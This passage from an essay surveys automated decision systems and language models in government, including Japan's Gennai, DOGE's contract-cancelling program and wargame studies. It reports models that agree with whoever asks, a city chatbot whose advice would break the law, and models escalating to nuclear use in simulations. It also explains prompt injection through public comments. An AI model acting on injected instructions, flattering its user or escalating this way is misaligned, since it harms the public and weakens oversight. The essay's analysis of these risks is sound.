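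People can also make one large mistake that affects everyone. The agency that had run MiDAS paid $3.9 billion in improper benefits during the pandemic, according to WDET's *Michigan Unemployment Agency Overpays $3.9 Billion in Improper Benefits, Audit Says*. The state's auditor general found that the agency's leaders had directly contributed to this through their actions and had been slow to deal with problems raised by federal officials and their own staff.

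### Systems that work

Denmark's tax authority fills in most people's tax returns using reports from employers, banks and others, and taxpayers correct any errors. Kleven and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied an experiment in which the authority audited thousands of randomly chosen taxpayers. They found almost no evasion on income reported by someone else, but a good deal on income people reported themselves. The experiment tested the effect of reporting by others, not of pre-filled returns, but pre-filling depends on those reports.

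Robodebt used the same kind of data, wages that Australian employers had reported to the tax office. An annual total suits an annual income tax, and it became misleading only when the department used it for a fortnightly benefit. Danish taxpayers also see the figures before they become final and can change them without first having to dispute a debt with a collector.

Better data can remove this error. Australian employers now report wages every payday, and the benefits agency can use those reports to fill in a claimant's earnings. This supports the argument that some failures come from missing context. Britain's Universal Credit had accurate payday reports from the start, but its rule for using them was faulty. The system counted wages by the month in which they arrived, so a mother whose payday moved because of a weekend could appear to have two wages in one month and none in the next.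 Her benefit then swung up and down although her pay had not changed. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the government had acted irrationally in refusing to fix this.

Machine learning can also help tax authorities choose whom to audit. In *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, Battaglini and colleagues (2022) trained a model on records of Italian tax audits and estimated that replacing the least productive tenth of audits with ones the model chose would raise detected evasion by as much as 38%. The estimate relies on past audits, so it is uncertain how well the model would do among people the authority never used to check. Like the Dutch model, it only selects cases, and an auditor then has to establish what the taxpayer owes. Whether it does harm therefore depends largely on how the authority treats people who made an honest mistake.

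Such successes receive much less attention than failures. Australia budgeted about A$30 million for its Royal Commission, and no government would spend that on an inquiry into a payment system that works. We therefore can't use the famous cases to estimate what share of automated systems fail. Failures could also be undercounted, because people who pay a false debt without appealing don't appear in the tribunal's records, and some bad systems may still be running unnoticed.

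Agencies could find out how often automated decisions are wrong by checking a random sample, as American states already do for food assistance. A small sample would be enough to expose a system as bad as MiDAS. If 93% of its fraud findings were wrong from the beginning, an official who checked ten at random in the first month would, on average, have found about nine mistakes.

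## Language models in government offices

Language models can read a letter from a person accused of owing money, which MiDAS and Robodebt could not do, although they were used to accuse people of owing money. Many governments have given language models to their officials since 2023, but so far with much less authority than the simpler software had. Most of the models give advice or prepare drafts. When one acts alone, it usually issues a document to which the applicant is clearly entitled.

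### Japan's Gennai

Japan is running one of the largest trials. Its Digital Agency built a platform called Gennai and began testing it with about 1,200 of its own staff in May 2025. 福澤 (2026), in *18万人の政府職員で国産AIを使って・育てる デジ庁の行政AI「源内」は最終実証フェーズへ*, reports that the current trial runs from May 2026 to March 2027 in 39 government bodies. It is open to about 180,000 officials, more than half of the general civil service. They can choose from about 40 applications for tasks such as translating documents, transcribing meetings and searching past statements in parliament, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Digital Agency Adds AI Agent to "Gennai" Govt Platform*.

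Much of the interest is in drafting answers to members of parliament, which keeps Japanese officials working late into the night. In a 2025 survey, departments needed an average of seven hours and 16 minutes to finish drafting answers to questions submitted in advance (The Straits Times' *Japan govt launches large-scale Gen AI pilot programme for civil servants*). A new Gennai application uses earlier answers and transcripts to produce several drafts within minutes, and predicts follow-up questions. It also has a mode that takes political considerations into account, according to UA.News' *Japan tests AI app for officials' parliamentary responses*.

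Hisashi Matsumoto, then digital minister, told the upper house in May 2026 that his staff had drafted that day's answer with Gennai and then checked the facts, and that he had approved the text himself (UDN's *日本政府AI「源內」上路 數位大臣曝國會答詢也靠AI*). This is the lowest level of delegation. It may also save less time than the quick drafts suggest, because part of the seven hours is spent researching the law and reviewing policy.

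On 20 October 2026 the agency began to add agents. An official can ask an agent for a whole piece of work, and it collects and organises the information and writes the document. A second tool, due around December, is meant to let officials without programming skills build web applications, with an agent carrying out up to hundreds of steps. Mynavi News' *政府職員18万人がAIエージェントを自作へ、デジタル庁「源内」は何ができる？* (2026) describes a 53-page standard for these tools. It requires people to check the output and confirm important operations, so the agents are at the middle level of delegation at most.

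The standard also warns of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document and the agent follows them instead of its user's. Government offices are unusually exposed to this. For example, Gennai can sort public comments on a proposed policy, and anyone can submit a comment.

The most ambitious part is a planned library of "skills". A skill sets out an official's working method for an agent, including its steps, criteria, reference documents and exceptions. Other ministries can download the skill and improve it. In an example from Jiji Press, a veteran official records that a certain member of parliament tends to ask about data, so that whoever drafts the minister's next answer will know.

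Such a note preserves the tacit knowledge that the veteran can put into words, but not his sense of when the member is only being polite. Somebody will also have to maintain the library, because members change committees and laws change, and an outdated skill could now mislead 39 bodies instead of one office. Nobody yet knows whether officials will use the library.

### A minister's agents and an AI "minister"

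Romania's digital minister, Bogdan Dumitru, has a doctorate in AI and uses several AI agents. He told Antena 3 CNN that the agents look for flaws in legislation and have helped him decipher the administration's many acronyms. Mediafax reports that they exchange messages with one another but may not contact anyone outside, publish anything or act in his name. He has to ration their use because his weekly allowance of tokens can run out.

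Albania appointed its chatbot Diella as Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence in September 2025. In practice, Diella has had two jobs and has exercised authority in only one.

That job is on the government's online portal, where people can ask the avatar for a family or marriage certificate. Its builder told WBUR that it delivers the certificate within seconds, with a digital seal. In a video message in November 2026, the avatar gave the government's own figures of more than three million interactions and help with over 160,000 sealed documents since January 2025 (*Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*). Issuing a certificate without an official is the highest level of delegation, but a family certificate only repeats what is in the register, so issuing one requires no judgment.

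Diella was given the title for its other job, cleaning up public contracts. A year after the appointment, the head of the procurement agency told investigative journalists that the project was still in development and its technical specifications were barely finished (ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026)). Diella therefore seems not to have decided any tenders. Prime Minister Edi Rama had also said that the government was not delegating final decisions to it, according to Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*.

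In November Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, to work on procurement alongside Diella. He promised that losing bidders would be able to check the whole process by hand (Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*). Diella would keep a virtual file on each business, so businesses would no longer have to gather documents for a bid (Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*). The files would save them this work even if no AI ever judged a bid.

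Prosecutors suspect leaders of the state agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group. The journalists' network OCCRP notes that the contracts under suspicion don't include Diella's development and that no court has convicted anyone. Prosecutors also suspect the group of having a businessman abducted to make him drop his complaints against more than a dozen tenders. A model that compared the bids would have had data showing that the complaints were withdrawn, but not any coercion behind it. It might be better at detecting conditions written to suit a single bidder, provided that the people who run it want to find them.

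### What "half of government" means

In April 2026, the United Arab Emirates' Cabinet announced a target of having AI agents run half of its government services (The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (2026)), but the target's meaning is unsettled. Mondal's *UAE to deploy agentic AI across 50% of government sectors* reports that the prime minister, when announcing it, spoke of AI that can run a series of actions "without human intervention". In August, officials extended the project to strategy and policy work under the slogan "Human leads, AI enables" (*UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026)). The two phrases describe opposite extremes of delegation to AI.

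Mohamed Roushdy, who runs information technology at a finance company in Abu Dhabi, thinks the 50% target is achievable if it counts services that AI only assists, especially simple ones with many users. He considers fully autonomous decisions in complex areas much harder (Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*). If assisted services count, the government could meet its target while officials still made every important decision.

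The government also says it will judge performance partly by the speed of adoption, which rewards a ministry for adding an agent to twenty minor services rather than making one important service work well. By late November the Cabinet had approved a strategy and a shared platform, FedAI, where ministries can build agents without setting up their own systems (Faisal (2026), in *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*). Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud are among its first 17 partners. These steps are preparation and don't show how many decisions agents now make.

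### How much time officials save

Britain's Government Digital Service gave Microsoft's assistant Copilot to about 20,000 civil servants for three months in late 2024. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day. But the users estimated this themselves, and people are not very good at judging how long a task would have taken without help.

The Department for Business and Trade tested the same product in the same months with 1,000 licences. Its users were also satisfied and reported saving time on emails and summaries. The evaluators went beyond the survey and watched a small number of people work. Those with Copilot made slides faster but worse, and their spreadsheet analysis was both slower and worse. The department found no evidence that the time saved had made it more productive. The evaluators may have missed a gain, because the trial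 was short and an office's output is hard to measure, but their findings show that the 26 minutes are weak evidence of higher productivity. Both trials used 2024 technology.

Japan's figures have the same weakness. In a survey in August and September 2026, before the agents were introduced, Gennai users reported saving an average of 110 minutes a week, though the savings varied widely (UA.News' *In Japan, AI saved civil servants 110 minutes of work per week*).

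| Working time saved per week | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Almost none | 34.6% |
| 1 to 3 hours | 35.1% |
| 3 to 5 hours | 10.9% |
| 5 to 10 hours | 5.2% |
| 10 hours or more | 3.2% |

If we take the middle of each range, and ten hours for the top group, we get almost exactly 110 minutes. On these assumptions, the 8.4% who claimed five hours or more account for nearly two fifths of all the time saved. Some of them may have found an excellent use for Gennai, and others may be enthusiasts. The 6,439 valid responses came from less than 4% of the officials with access, and those who like a tool are probably more willing to answer a survey about it. However, 31.2% of respondents rarely or never use Gennai, so the low savings partly reflect infrequent use rather than what the model can do.

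The Digital Agency could improve on this at little cost. It is introducing the agents in stages, so it could choose at random which offices get them first and compare how many hours each office takes to answer parliament, which the government already measures.

### Case notes in child welfare

The Toronto researchers who tested a small Llama model on child welfare notes wanted help with a harder problem than saving time on drafts. Their partner agency feared that it was staying involved with some families for too long, which is stressful for those families and takes caseworkers away from other families. The longest case in the data lasted 840 days.

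Each family that receives lasting support gets a service plan in its first month, with goals such as a father learning to control his anger. The agency reviews the plan every six months. Moon and colleagues analysed the notes by hand and found that in most cases roughly half of them concerned work on the plan, a share that held steady throughout the case. In the longest cases, the share fell in the second half as new problems displaced work on the plan, and a new plan raised it only briefly.

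That fall could be a valuable warning. A program that detected a case drifting away from its plan could suggest a new plan months before the next review, without judging the family. But in longer cases the model became slightly more likely to report progress on a goal where there was none, and such errors hide the drift the agency wanted to detect.

The practitioners on the team concluded that the tool could point out gaps in ordinary work but missed the turning points in a case that take a social worker's training to recognise, which were what they most wanted help with. A stronger model might catch some of these, but the agency would still have to decide how to respond, for instance whether to make a new plan or wait when a case goes to court.

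### Advice to the public

A member of the public may act on a poor suggestion that a caseworker could ignore. New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023, using Microsoft's technology and the city's web pages. In March 2024 the news site The Markup found that following the chatbot's advice could mean breaking the law. It told landlords that they didn't have to accept tenants with housing vouchers, employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips, and shops that they could refuse cash.

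Missing data can't be the main excuse, because the city had published the correct rules. Tenants whom a landlord turned away would never have seen the chat, so they couldn't have complained about it. The city kept the chatbot online and strengthened its warnings that answers might be wrong. Such warnings protect the city more than the public, since a shopkeeper who has to check every answer might as well start with the official page. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would shut the chatbot down to save money.

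Later tests suggest that the problem was not limited to New York. For its CitizenQuery-UK test (2026), the Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, asked a range of models more than 22,000 questions about public services and compared the answers with official guidance. Many answers were right, but quality varied, and the models rarely declined to answer when they lacked the correct information. One small model incorrectly answered that a parent needs a court order to add a former partner's name to a child's birth certificate.

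Legal research tools have had similar trouble. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) tested commercial products that search real cases and statutes before answering. They gave false or unsupported answers to between about a sixth and a third of the questions. The researchers chose difficult questions, some with false premises, and tested versions from 2024, so the best current tools probably have lower error rates. The more lasting finding is that having the right document available did not guarantee that the model used it correctly.

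### "Munchable" contracts

In early 2025 a software engineer at DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, wrote a program to find contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The program used a language model to label each contract as "munchable" or not. ProPublica obtained the code and published an analysis of it that June.

The program gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or some 2,500 words, which often covered little more than the formal opening pages. It then had the model assess whether the department's own staff could do the work, without any information about what those staff did. The model also misread prices, valuing around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth only thousands of dollars. The list of more than 2,000 "munchable" contracts included the maintenance of a gene-sequencing machine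 used to develop cancer treatments.

Most of these faults were in the harness and the instructions. A newer model given the whole contract would probably have understood it better, and the program could have taken the prices from a public database. But nobody can tell from a contract whether a hospital can manage without the machine, and neither the model nor the engineer, who was new to the department, asked anyone who knew.

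The program's output was formally only advisory. The department said its staff reviewed the contracts before cancelling any, and ProPublica linked at least two dozen cancellations to the list. It is not known how much the reviewers relied on the label. The engineer, who left the government that spring, said that mistakes had been made and that he wouldn't recommend acting on his code's output without checking it. It is unclear whether the department ever corrected the program or tested it again.

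### Writing and repealing regulations

The same administration also wants to use models to help with a larger task, changing federal regulations. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that DOGE planned to use an AI tool to review about 200,000 of them and eliminate half. The housing department had already used the tool on more than 1,000 regulatory sections, and an employee there said it had wrongly flagged existing rules as misinterpretations of the law.

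In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft new rules with Google's model Gemini. A presentation to staff suggested the model could do 80% to 90% of the writing. The department's chief lawyer said a first draft should take about 20 minutes, and reportedly told a meeting, "We want good enough." *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) describes tools that other agencies are building to sort public comments, and one reported by the Treasury that identifies regulations for repeal and drafts the documents.

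Writing the text is only part of making a rule. An American agency normally has to publish its proposal, let the public comment, consider the evidence, respond to every significant comment and explain its choice. Repealing a rule requires the same steps. The leading case concerns the Department of Transportation itself, whose road safety agency withdrew a requirement in 1981 that new cars have either airbags or automatic seat belts, because the belts seemed unlikely to save many lives. The Supreme Court overturned the repeal in 1983 because the agency had not even considered requiring airbags alone.

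A court also judges only the reasons that the agency gave at the time, and it may reject them if they are not the real ones. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the census because the official explanation appeared contrived. Language models can produce a respectable argument for almost any conclusion. If officials choose the result first and then ask a model for reasons, a court may reject those reasons even if they are well written.

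For each step, the practical issue is whether officials can check the model's work with less effort than doing it themselves.

| Step | What a model can do | What officials can check |
|---|---|---|
| Find rules to change | Search for conflicts and outdated provisions | Each rule it flags, but not easily those it missed |
| Study the law and evidence | Summarise statutes, cases and research | A claim about one case, but not easily about all of them |
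| Draft the proposal | Write the rule and its explanation | The text, if specialists have time to read it closely |
| Sort the comments | Group them and summarise the arguments | The summaries, but not easily what they leave out |
| Choose the policy | Set out options and objections | Nothing to check against, since the choice is theirs |
| Explain the choice | Put the reasons into good prose | Whether these were their reasons |

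The second row follows Ascher's example. A lawyer can easily check that a rule fits the holding of one case, but checking it against every relevant precedent means doing the research again. He concludes that agencies shouldn't use a model where checking takes as much effort as the original work, and that the amount of text it produces should depend on how much the staff can review.

Public comments are the hardest case. In 2024 the Supreme Court suspended an air pollution plan because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to answer a concern raised in comments about whether the plan still made sense if some states dropped out. Suppose only one of 10,000 comments makes such a point. If staff read a random sample of 500 to check the model's summary, they have a 5% chance of seeing it. Even if ten comments make the point, the chance of seeing at least one is only about 40%.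 Staff could therefore find that the summaries are good on average and still miss an objection that leads a court to block the rule.

Ascher suggests testing models on old rulemakings, where the agency already knows which comments mattered. That is a better test, though a model may have learned about the famous disputes in training. It would also allow a fair comparison by showing how many comments human readers missed. A model that found an objection that tired staff had overlooked among 10,000 letters would be useful even if nobody trusted its summaries.

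Models also tend to agree with whoever is asking. Ascher wants officials to ask for the strongest objections before reaching a conclusion, to repeat important questions because answers vary, and to show reviewers the prompts as well as the output. A reviewer could then see, for example, whether an official had asked only for reasons to repeal a rule. He quotes the law professor Bridget Dooling on his larger worry: "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." He thinks officials work out their views by drafting, and may not do so if a model drafts for them.

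He regards language models as capable junior staff, useful for research, drafting and criticism under real supervision, and is very sceptical of plans to automate most of the work. His view seems right for contested rules, but the Department of Transportation's 20 minutes may be enough for correcting a form number.

### The office or the model

Lewis (2026), in *AI in government*, blames slow progress mainly on government itself. Her example is federal employees' retirement files, which are kept on paper underground in Boyers, Pennsylvania. A model could extract the data from a scanned file immediately, but somebody still has to fetch and handle the paper, so the total wait would barely shorten, as Amdahl's law predicts. Lewis also blames approvals by several offices, outdated systems, and budget rules that often stop an agency from keeping what it saves.

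The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* reports that 70% of government bodies in Britain called a lack of skills a barrier to AI, and that a parliamentary committee found no systematic way of sharing lessons from pilot projects. In a trade union's 2024 survey of 2,000 Australian public servants, 92% said they had received no training in AI. Some records exist only on paper. Others are hard to use because of unclear rules, months of approvals or contracts in which an agency gave away the right to reuse its own data. Agencies that lack skilled staff hire contractors at three or four times the cost per person, and may then have no one who can judge what the contractors sell.

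Ben Green, the critic of human oversight policies, thinks the tools themselves often disappoint. In *Using AI to Reform Government is Much Harder Than it Looks* (2025), he argues that passing a bar exam is not evidence that a tool can do a lawyer's job. He quotes a federal employee who found DOGE's new chatbot "about as good as an intern". He also describes child welfare workers in Allegheny County who ignored a tool because it predicted a child's safety over two years, while they needed to know whether the child was safe that night.

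His doubt that AI could handle real government software is less convincing now that agents have moved Bun, a million-line project, to another language, though Bun had far better tests than most ministries' systems. The Allegheny example holds up much better, because predicting the wrong thing more accurately would be no more useful.

Lewis expects limits to remain even for far more capable AI. She argues that a government couldn't simply feed everything into one system and state the outcome it wants, because nobody can define "everything" across hundreds of thousands of data sources, systems and legal powers. This is a strong objection to doing it soon but a weaker one to ever doing it, since agents could do much of the tedious work of scanning files, mapping databases and replacing old code, though they can't give themselves the legal right to read another agency's records.

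The two explanations are also harder to separate than Green and Lewis suggest. New York's chatbot failed even though the right information was published and available, which supports Green, while the retirement files support Lewis. But the Canadian agency's notes were so sensitive that the researchers used a small model on local machines. What looks like a limit of the model was therefore partly a result of the data rules, and better models will not help an office that is not allowed to use them.

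Japan may soon provide a cleaner comparison. Its Digital Agency chose seven Japanese models, including a 70-billion-parameter descendant of the Llama 3.1 family, for officials to try within Gennai, and plans to publish the results around January 2027. If officials doing the same work on the same platform get much further with a stronger model, then the model was holding them back, but if they notice little difference, the obstacle was probably the paperwork around it. However, the agency intends to rely partly on usage logs, surveys and a "like" button, which can favour fluent answers that are wrong.

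## Experiments on policy choice, mediation and international crises

Officials who draft with Gennai mostly write for ministers who have already decided on a policy. Deciding can mean setting tax rates, finding terms that opponents will accept or responding to another country's threat. Governments have left these decisions to people, so evidence on how AI would make them comes from games, online experiments and simulated wars.

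### Tax rates learned in a simulated economy

High taxes pay for redistribution but give people less reason to work and more reason to avoid tax. As with the rule for auditing claims, past records don't show how people would respond to rates that nobody has tried. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) simulated these responses instead.

Their main economy is a small grid world with four or ten inhabitants, each controlled by a neural network. The inhabitants gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses, and some earn more per house than others. A run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year another neural network, the planner, sets the tax rate for each income bracket. The simulation then shares the revenue equally among the inhabitants.

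Both sides learn by trial and error. Each inhabitant tries to maximise

utility = (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − L,

where C is its money, L is the work it has done and η determines how quickly extra money loses its value. The planner tries to maximise a measure of welfare for the whole economy, such as productivity multiplied by equality. Each change in the tax rates also changes what the inhabitants should do, which makes learning unstable. Zheng and colleagues therefore introduced the cost of working gradually, then exposed the inhabitants to random taxes, and only afterwards let the planner start optimising.

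The main comparison was with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly incomes respond to tax. In a very simple economy, where each person decides once how much to work, Saez's formula is optimal and the planner learned almost the same rates, which is a good sign that the method works. In the grid world, the planner did better than the formula.

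| Measure of welfare | Gain over Saez, 4 inhabitants | Gain over Saez, 10 inhabitants |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility, weighted towards the poor | 8% | 2% |
| Productivity × equality | 12% | 8.6% |

*The AI Economist* (2020), a first version of the study, reported a 16% gain in the trade-off between equality and productivity, so the exact size shouldn't be taken too seriously. The planner did better than Saez's formula because the formula assumes that people respond to taxes independently of one another. In the grid world, a skilled builder who faces a higher tax buys less wood, which lowers the income of the poorer gatherers. The inhabitants also learned a form of tax avoidance that nobody had programmed, earning a lot in one year and little in the next to reduce their total bill. A finance ministry could use such a simulation to look for loopholes in a draft tax law, even if it didn't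 adopt the planner's tax rates.

In the four-inhabitant economy, the planner set an odd tax schedule, with the highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and the lowest on the brackets just above and below. Zheng and colleagues write that they can't give an intuitive explanation of its schedules. A finance minister who adopted one would have to explain it to parliament.

The researchers also had to choose how to measure welfare. If a tax raises equality from 0.5 to 0.6 and lowers output from 100 to 90, the product of the two rises from 50 to 54. The planner would therefore introduce the tax, but a government that cared more about output would not. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the planner's advantage depends on this choice and on the simulation including all the ways people would respond. People in the grid world can't emigrate, work for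 cash or vote the planner out. Zheng and colleagues say their results are not ready for real policy, and a follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), gives a similar warning about its own results.

### A redistribution rule that people voted for

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, tested their rule for dividing a common fund on real people, who judged it by voting. In each round of the game, four players receive coins and decide how many to put into the fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule divides it among the players. One player receives ten coins a round, and the other three each receive the same smaller number, or ten in the equal version.

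Suppose the rich player puts in five of his ten coins and the three poor players each put in their only two. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. The three standard rules divide it as follows.

| Rule | Principle | Rich player gets | Each poor player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | In proportion to coins put in | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | In proportion to the share of one's own coins put in | 2.5 | 5.0 |

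Only the libertarian rule gives the rich player back more than the five coins he put in. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poor players quickly learned to contribute more, but the rich player did not. Under the strict egalitarian rule, contributions declined over time, because a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin she puts in and receives her share of everyone else's money anyway.

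To find a more popular rule, the researchers recorded people playing and trained neural networks to imitate their play and votes. They then trained another network to find the rules that won the most votes from these simulated players. New people played under the resulting rule, and the researchers used their data to improve the imitations and repeated the process.

The final rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one but returned almost nothing to players who put in less than about half their coins. In the deciding experiments, each group played ten rounds under this rule and ten under a rival, then voted on which to play again.

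| Rival rule | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66% |
| Libertarian | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 55% |
| Rule trained on purely self-interested simulated players | 57% |
| Human referees | 63% |

The AI's rule had no clear lead over the liberal egalitarian rule when the coins were distributed most unequally. The human referees were 61 former players who had practised for about an hour and earned £2 per vote. They had a lifetime's experience of what people consider fair, but they weren't economists or politicians. Their main mistake was to give too little credit to poor players who contributed most of their coins.

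The rule trained on self-interested players gave most of the fund to the three poor players, who made up the majority. The real rich players then stopped contributing, and the poor ones also lost. When everyone started with the same number of coins, however, the two rules were about equally popular. Zheng and colleagues also trained the AI Economist's planner on self-interested inhabitants, so its tax schedule might fail with real taxpayers for reasons similar to those in the unequal game.

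The setting made voting much easier than it is in politics. The experiment took about half an hour and paid at most £8. Players tried both rules before choosing, which voters can't do with two tax systems. They had no reason to vote tactically, since each vote raised the chance of playing under the preferred rule by 25 percentage points. Each vote was between only two rules, so the council's problem, where each of three projects beats one of the others, could not arise.

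Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a rule designed to win votes can also sacrifice a minority. They reject "AI government" and present their method as a way to develop proposals, leaving the decision to elected people. The results are encouraging for that role, because the method found a combination of principles that players preferred to each of the standard ones.

### Statements that a group can accept

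A mediator looks for a position that nearly everyone can accept, not just one that can win a vote. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) tested an AI mediator on more than 5,000 people in Britain. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind called it the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Small groups used it to discuss topics such as immigration and the minimum wage.

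Each member first writes an opinion. One language model drafts several group statements, and a second predicts how strongly each member would endorse each draft. The members criticise the most promising statement, and the machine revises it.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's a little more than 56% of the time. Two equally good mediators would each get 50%, so the advantage is modest. The human mediators were participants paid to write good statements, and a professional might have done better. Tessler and colleagues reported that agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. On an evenly divided question, that equals about four people in 100 changing sides. The machine's revised statements also took up the critics' points, so it did not achieve this simply by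 siding with the majority.

Agreeing on a statement is much easier than agreeing on a decision. The housing director's advisers might all endorse the sentence "The city should protect the tenants of the tower block without endangering its finances," but she would still not know whether to sell the building. Participants in the experiment gave up nothing by endorsing a statement, so they had little reason to lie about their views. In a real negotiation, the finance office would want something in return for dropping the sale, and each side would try to hide the least it would accept. The experiment therefore provides evidence that a model can write a fair summary of a disagreement, but hardly any about whether it can broker a deal.

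*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a later paper on the same system, is fairly open about this. It defines common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing it. It also describes a more modest use for the machine, listing what the group agrees on and what it still has to discuss. This would help the director more than a carefully balanced sentence. If the list showed that her advisers agreed nobody should have to move before the spring, they could spend the meeting on who pays for the repairs.

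Other critics object to consensus as a goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites an argument by Volpe that Habermas himself did not want discussion steered towards consensus. A group can also agree on something false. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the machine gives participants no information about the subject, so advisers who all underestimated the cost of repairs could agree on a well-written statement that repeats the error.

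People also have to read and write throughout the discussion, which limits how many can take part. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes letting AI representatives deliberate for them. This would save time, but the people represented would not have heard the other side's reasons, and might be no readier to accept an outcome they disliked.

### Simulated wars

In a crisis between states, no mediator can make both sides take part, and a mistake can kill millions of people. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early experiment. The researchers tested five language models, with a single model controlling all eight invented countries in each simulation. On each of 14 simulated days, the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences.

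All the models escalated at the start, even when the simulation began without a conflict, and none de-escalated significantly afterwards. They also tended to build up their armed forces. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, but a version of GPT-4 without the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm used them in about 7% of its actions, once with the explanation "We have it! Let's use it." With GPT-3.5 in the peaceful starting scenario, nuclear strikes made up only 0.2% of all actions, but that was still more than one per simulation.

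These models date from 2023. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, is one of the few studies to compare models with people. It involved 214 national security experts and a fictional crisis between the United States and China with no nuclear options. The models and experts broadly agreed on many choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario significantly affected their answers.

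*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in a much longer confrontation. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games.

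| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with a threat of strategic strikes, or worse | Games that reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because the simulation randomly escalated its chosen action to imitate an accident. Gemini chose all-out war once. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Threats worked badly, since opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions.

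GPT-5.2's behaviour varied most with the situation. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Its share of wins also rose, from zero to 75%, in games with deadlines. An agency that tested it only in open-ended crises might have judged it too timid. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne can't attribute the whole change to time pressure.

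The game's rules favoured force, since the side that acted more forcefully usually gained territory and a large enough lead won the game. The prompts also described one of the leaders as unpredictable and willing to take risks. A human player who wanted to win might have used nuclear weapons as well, but no humans played, so we can't tell whether 95% is unusually high. But the rules did not make escalation inevitable. When GPT-5.2 played against itself, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, such as alerts and displays of force.

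The rates are therefore a poor predictor of what these models would do in a real crisis. It is still worrying that the models pursued victory as the game defined it and rarely ruled out nuclear use, because a real government could also give a model too narrow a goal.

### The same question, asked five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models single questions instead of a long game. Two experts wrote its 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation. The researchers, from a Washington think tank and the company Scale AI, varied the wording and the country the model was advising. They asked each version five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could choose no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force.

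Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but threatened to use them in 8% to 22%. GPT-5.2 took part in both this study and Payne's, so a newer model can't explain the contrast between them. Part of the contrast comes from comparing a rate per answer with a rate per game. A model that used nuclear weapons in 2% of turns, independently of what had happened before, would use them in about 28% of games lasting 16 turns, roughly the average length in Payne's tournament. GPT-5.2 used them in 64% of its games there, and the rules, the accidents and an opponent who kept escalating probably explain the rest of the difference.

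This also makes it hard to say whether models have become more or less aggressive since 2023. Payne's games had far more nuclear use than Rivera and colleagues' simulations, but Payne's games began in a crisis between two hostile nuclear powers. To compare model generations, researchers would have to run the newer models in the older simulation, whose code is public.

The answers also varied when only the order of the options changed. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek's model to 72% for Google's. For 24% of the prompts, a model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An official who followed Ascher's advice to repeat important questions would notice the variation. But consistent advice isn't necessarily cautious, since Google's model was the most consistent and also chose nuclear use most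 often.

Several changes to the question affected the results.

- **Country:** Models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.
- **Framing:** Sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for three of the eight models, by up to eight percentage points.
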